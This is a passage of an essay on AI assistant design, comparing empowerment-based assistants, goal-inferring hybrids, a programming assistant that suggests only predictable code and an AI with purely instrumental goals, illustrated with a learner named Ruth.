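However, the figures in the second column have to describe enjoyment alone. If the assistant learned them from Ruth's choices, they might already include what the activities lead to, and the bonus would count those benefits twice. Suppose an opera season is worth 23 to her in all and has 2 bits, while a course is worth 22 in all and has 3 bits. With c at 2, the opera scores 27 and the course 28, so the assistant recommends the course even though it is worth less to her. A mixture therefore relies on something close to the two-value claim, though it does not need the sorting claim.

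Du and colleagues suggest a different hybrid for the grid experiment. Whenever the goal-inferring assistant had put a block on the goal, switching to empowerment would have moved the block away. To switch, the assistant must notice that it is stuck, which is easier than working out why the person wants to be on that square. Switching would not help if the person were content and the assistant were wrong about what she enjoyed.

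Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting a person's probable goals, which would also produce a mixture. Designers would choose how fast the assistant learns and how fast it forgets, placing it somewhere between an agent that only empowers people and one that only serves their known goals. Forgetting is useful for the reason Dewey gave. If Ruth loses interest in interpreting after a day on the wards, an assistant that forgets slowly will keep steering her toward it for months.

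### Leaving the choice to the person

An assistant could also avoid judging goals by doing only what the person would obviously have done anyway. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a programming assistant on this principle. To train it, they used a language model, which estimates how a text is likely to continue.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
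2. Have the language model estimate how probable the actual continuation was, word by word.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

The version tested on people used a threshold of one in sixteen, or about 0.06. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05. The first three together have a probability of about 0.65, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.03, so the assistant suggests three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

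The reasoning comes from effective empowerment, which gives little weight to a person's predictable actions. The assistant writes the predictable words and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make, without ever counting what she could do next or asking what she wants.

Eighteen people each worked on one of two set problems, either simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to short suggestions.

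| Measure | Trained assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| People who would more enjoy using it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions that people accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the other differences that Ellis and colleagues tested are unlikely to be. The 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* interprets the preference to mean that people like assistants that do the easy tasks and leave the interesting work to them.

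The study can't establish that interpretation. On the questionnaire, participants said which assistant they would most enjoy using, but not whether they enjoyed the programming. Someone who disliked the programming would also prefer an assistant that interrupted less and left less to delete. The participants had not chosen the problems, and they had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem before using either assistant. To study programming that people value for its own sake, researchers would want volunteers working on their own projects, some of them unaided. They could then take the assistant away and see who carried on for pleasure, as the psychologists did with the children and the felt-tip pens.

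### Predictable steps that people want to take

The method also assumes that people are happy to give up the predictable parts of an activity. This is often true of programming, but a person may want to take a step herself even when an observer can predict it.

| | Ruth would like someone else to do it | Ruth wants to do it herself |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can predict what she would do | Writing her address on the enrolment form | Knitting the next row of a scarf |
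| The assistant cannot predict what she would do | Choosing among forty home insurance policies | Making conversation in Spanish |

An assistant that took over every predictable step would make the right choice about the form and the conversation. But it would also knit Ruth's scarf for her and leave her to deal with the insurance alone. The scarf is a fair test because Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that act for people whenever their next action is predictable. Verb exercises are another difficulty, since the correct answers are entirely predictable but Ruth may want to write them out to learn them.

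A commenter on Cannell's essay calls empowerment both a means and an end, because being powerful is enjoyable as well as useful. But the commenter prefers power that a person has earned, and compares unearned power to playing a video game with a bonus that makes the player invincible. An assistant that simply handed people new options would still be giving them something useful, but it would remove some of the enjoyment.

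These problems are milder when the assistant only makes suggestions. The programmers ignored or rejected more than nine in ten suggestions and lost little by it. By accepting or refusing each one, they chose which parts of the work to hand over, without having to say whether programming was a means or an end. A suggestion can still do damage, because someone who has seen the answer to a crossword clue can no longer work it out themselves. Ruth would need to be able to switch suggestions off for activities like this.

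An assistant that carries out orders can also leave big decisions to the person. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because people can give orders by mistake. In their example, with a person who errs 10% of the time, the robot asks once and then obeys. It obeys because a person whose orders were never carried out could not attain the goals behind them. If Ruth tells such an assistant to spend the $3,000 on a week by the sea, it checks that she means it and then books the week. This answers the worry about endless saving better than a tuned discount rate does, though Ruth has to think of the holiday herself.

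### A kitchen in which every goal is a means

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose building an AI that has no ends of its own. They first imagine a person who wants to bake one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But he has no cocoa, and because getting some is only a means to the cake, he has to be careful while he does it. If he smashes the eggs in his hurry to get to the shop, he can't bake the cake.

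They then move the cake example to a restaurant, where a chef bakes the cake only because a customer has ordered it and the chef wants the restaurant to succeed. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients. Other chefs are working beside him, so he puts the eggs back where the others will look for them and leaves the counter clear. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost everything that happens in a restaurant, and a chef who respects other people's need for them will rarely get in anyone's way.

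Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an AI might not need a final goal. An AI whose goals were all instrumental, like those in the restaurant example, would do its tasks, keep generally useful things available and make its behaviour easy for others to predict. They present this as a direction for research and have yet to define the implicit constraints precisely. The proposal also assumes that most people's goals depend on the same few resources.

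This kind of assistant would use resources when asked, as the chef uses flour when somebody orders a cake, whereas an agent that maximizes options would hoard them. It would pay for Ruth's holiday when she asked, without having to work out why she wanted it. While arranging the holiday, it would take care not to lose her passport or miss her enrolment deadline.

Yet the contrast between the two kitchens depends less on the difference between means and ends than it seems to. The first baker neglects the oven because he cares about only one thing. An ordinary person who bakes for the love of it has other ends too. She wants to bake again next week, and perhaps to feed her children, so she looks after the oven and can be as careful as someone with no ends at all.

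The argument also leaves out the cook who loves cooking. Suppose a considerate robot joins the kitchen and bakes all the day's cakes before the cook arrives. It leaves the counters clean, the eggs in their usual place and the customers satisfied. It has obstructed none of the purposes that the restaurant's employees share, but it has taken away the part of the day that the cook enjoyed most. He wanted the cakes left for him to bake. Almost nobody else needs unbaked cakes, so a rule that protects generally useful things will not protect them.

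The robot could avoid this by treating "bake the cakes myself" as another goal it should not obstruct. But then it has to know that the cook has this goal, and that a colleague who bakes only for the wages would be glad to find the work done.

### Whether to help and how

An assistant doesn't always need to work out how much of a goal is a means and how much is an end. The total is enough to decide whether to help Ruth enrol, as it is for the choice between Spanish and bookkeeping.

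The division between enjoyment and job prospects matters when the assistant can supply the result without the activity. Suppose it finds that Ruth's Spanish is already good enough to pass the examination next week and get the certificate without the class. She could then spend her Tuesdays at concerts, which are worth 5, instead of in the class, which is worth 22 in total. If the class is worth 4 as enjoyment and 18 for the job, taking the examination now gives her 18 + 5 = 23, so she should take it. If the class is worth 6 as enjoyment and 16 for the job, taking the examination now gives her only 21, so she should stay in the class. An assistant that knew only the total of 22 could not tell her which to choose.

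Cannell's repair and the mixtures of options with inferred goals leave the assistant to estimate these amounts. Wentworth and Lorell's constraints and a rule about predictable steps govern how it behaves while helping, but they don't determine which activities Ruth would be sorry to lose. Du and colleagues raise the same issue about a person in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path for her or carry her, and which is better depends on the situation. She might be glad to be carried if she were on her way to an operation, but she would not be if she were out for her daily walk.

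Often the assistant can ask, "Shall I do this for you?" Ruth might say no to help with her verbs because she enjoys them, because she needs the practice, or because her grandmother taught her to write them out by hand. The assistant can respect her answer without knowing the reason. It would need the reason only to predict when her answer will change. For example, if she wanted the practice, she may be glad of the help once she has passed the examination.
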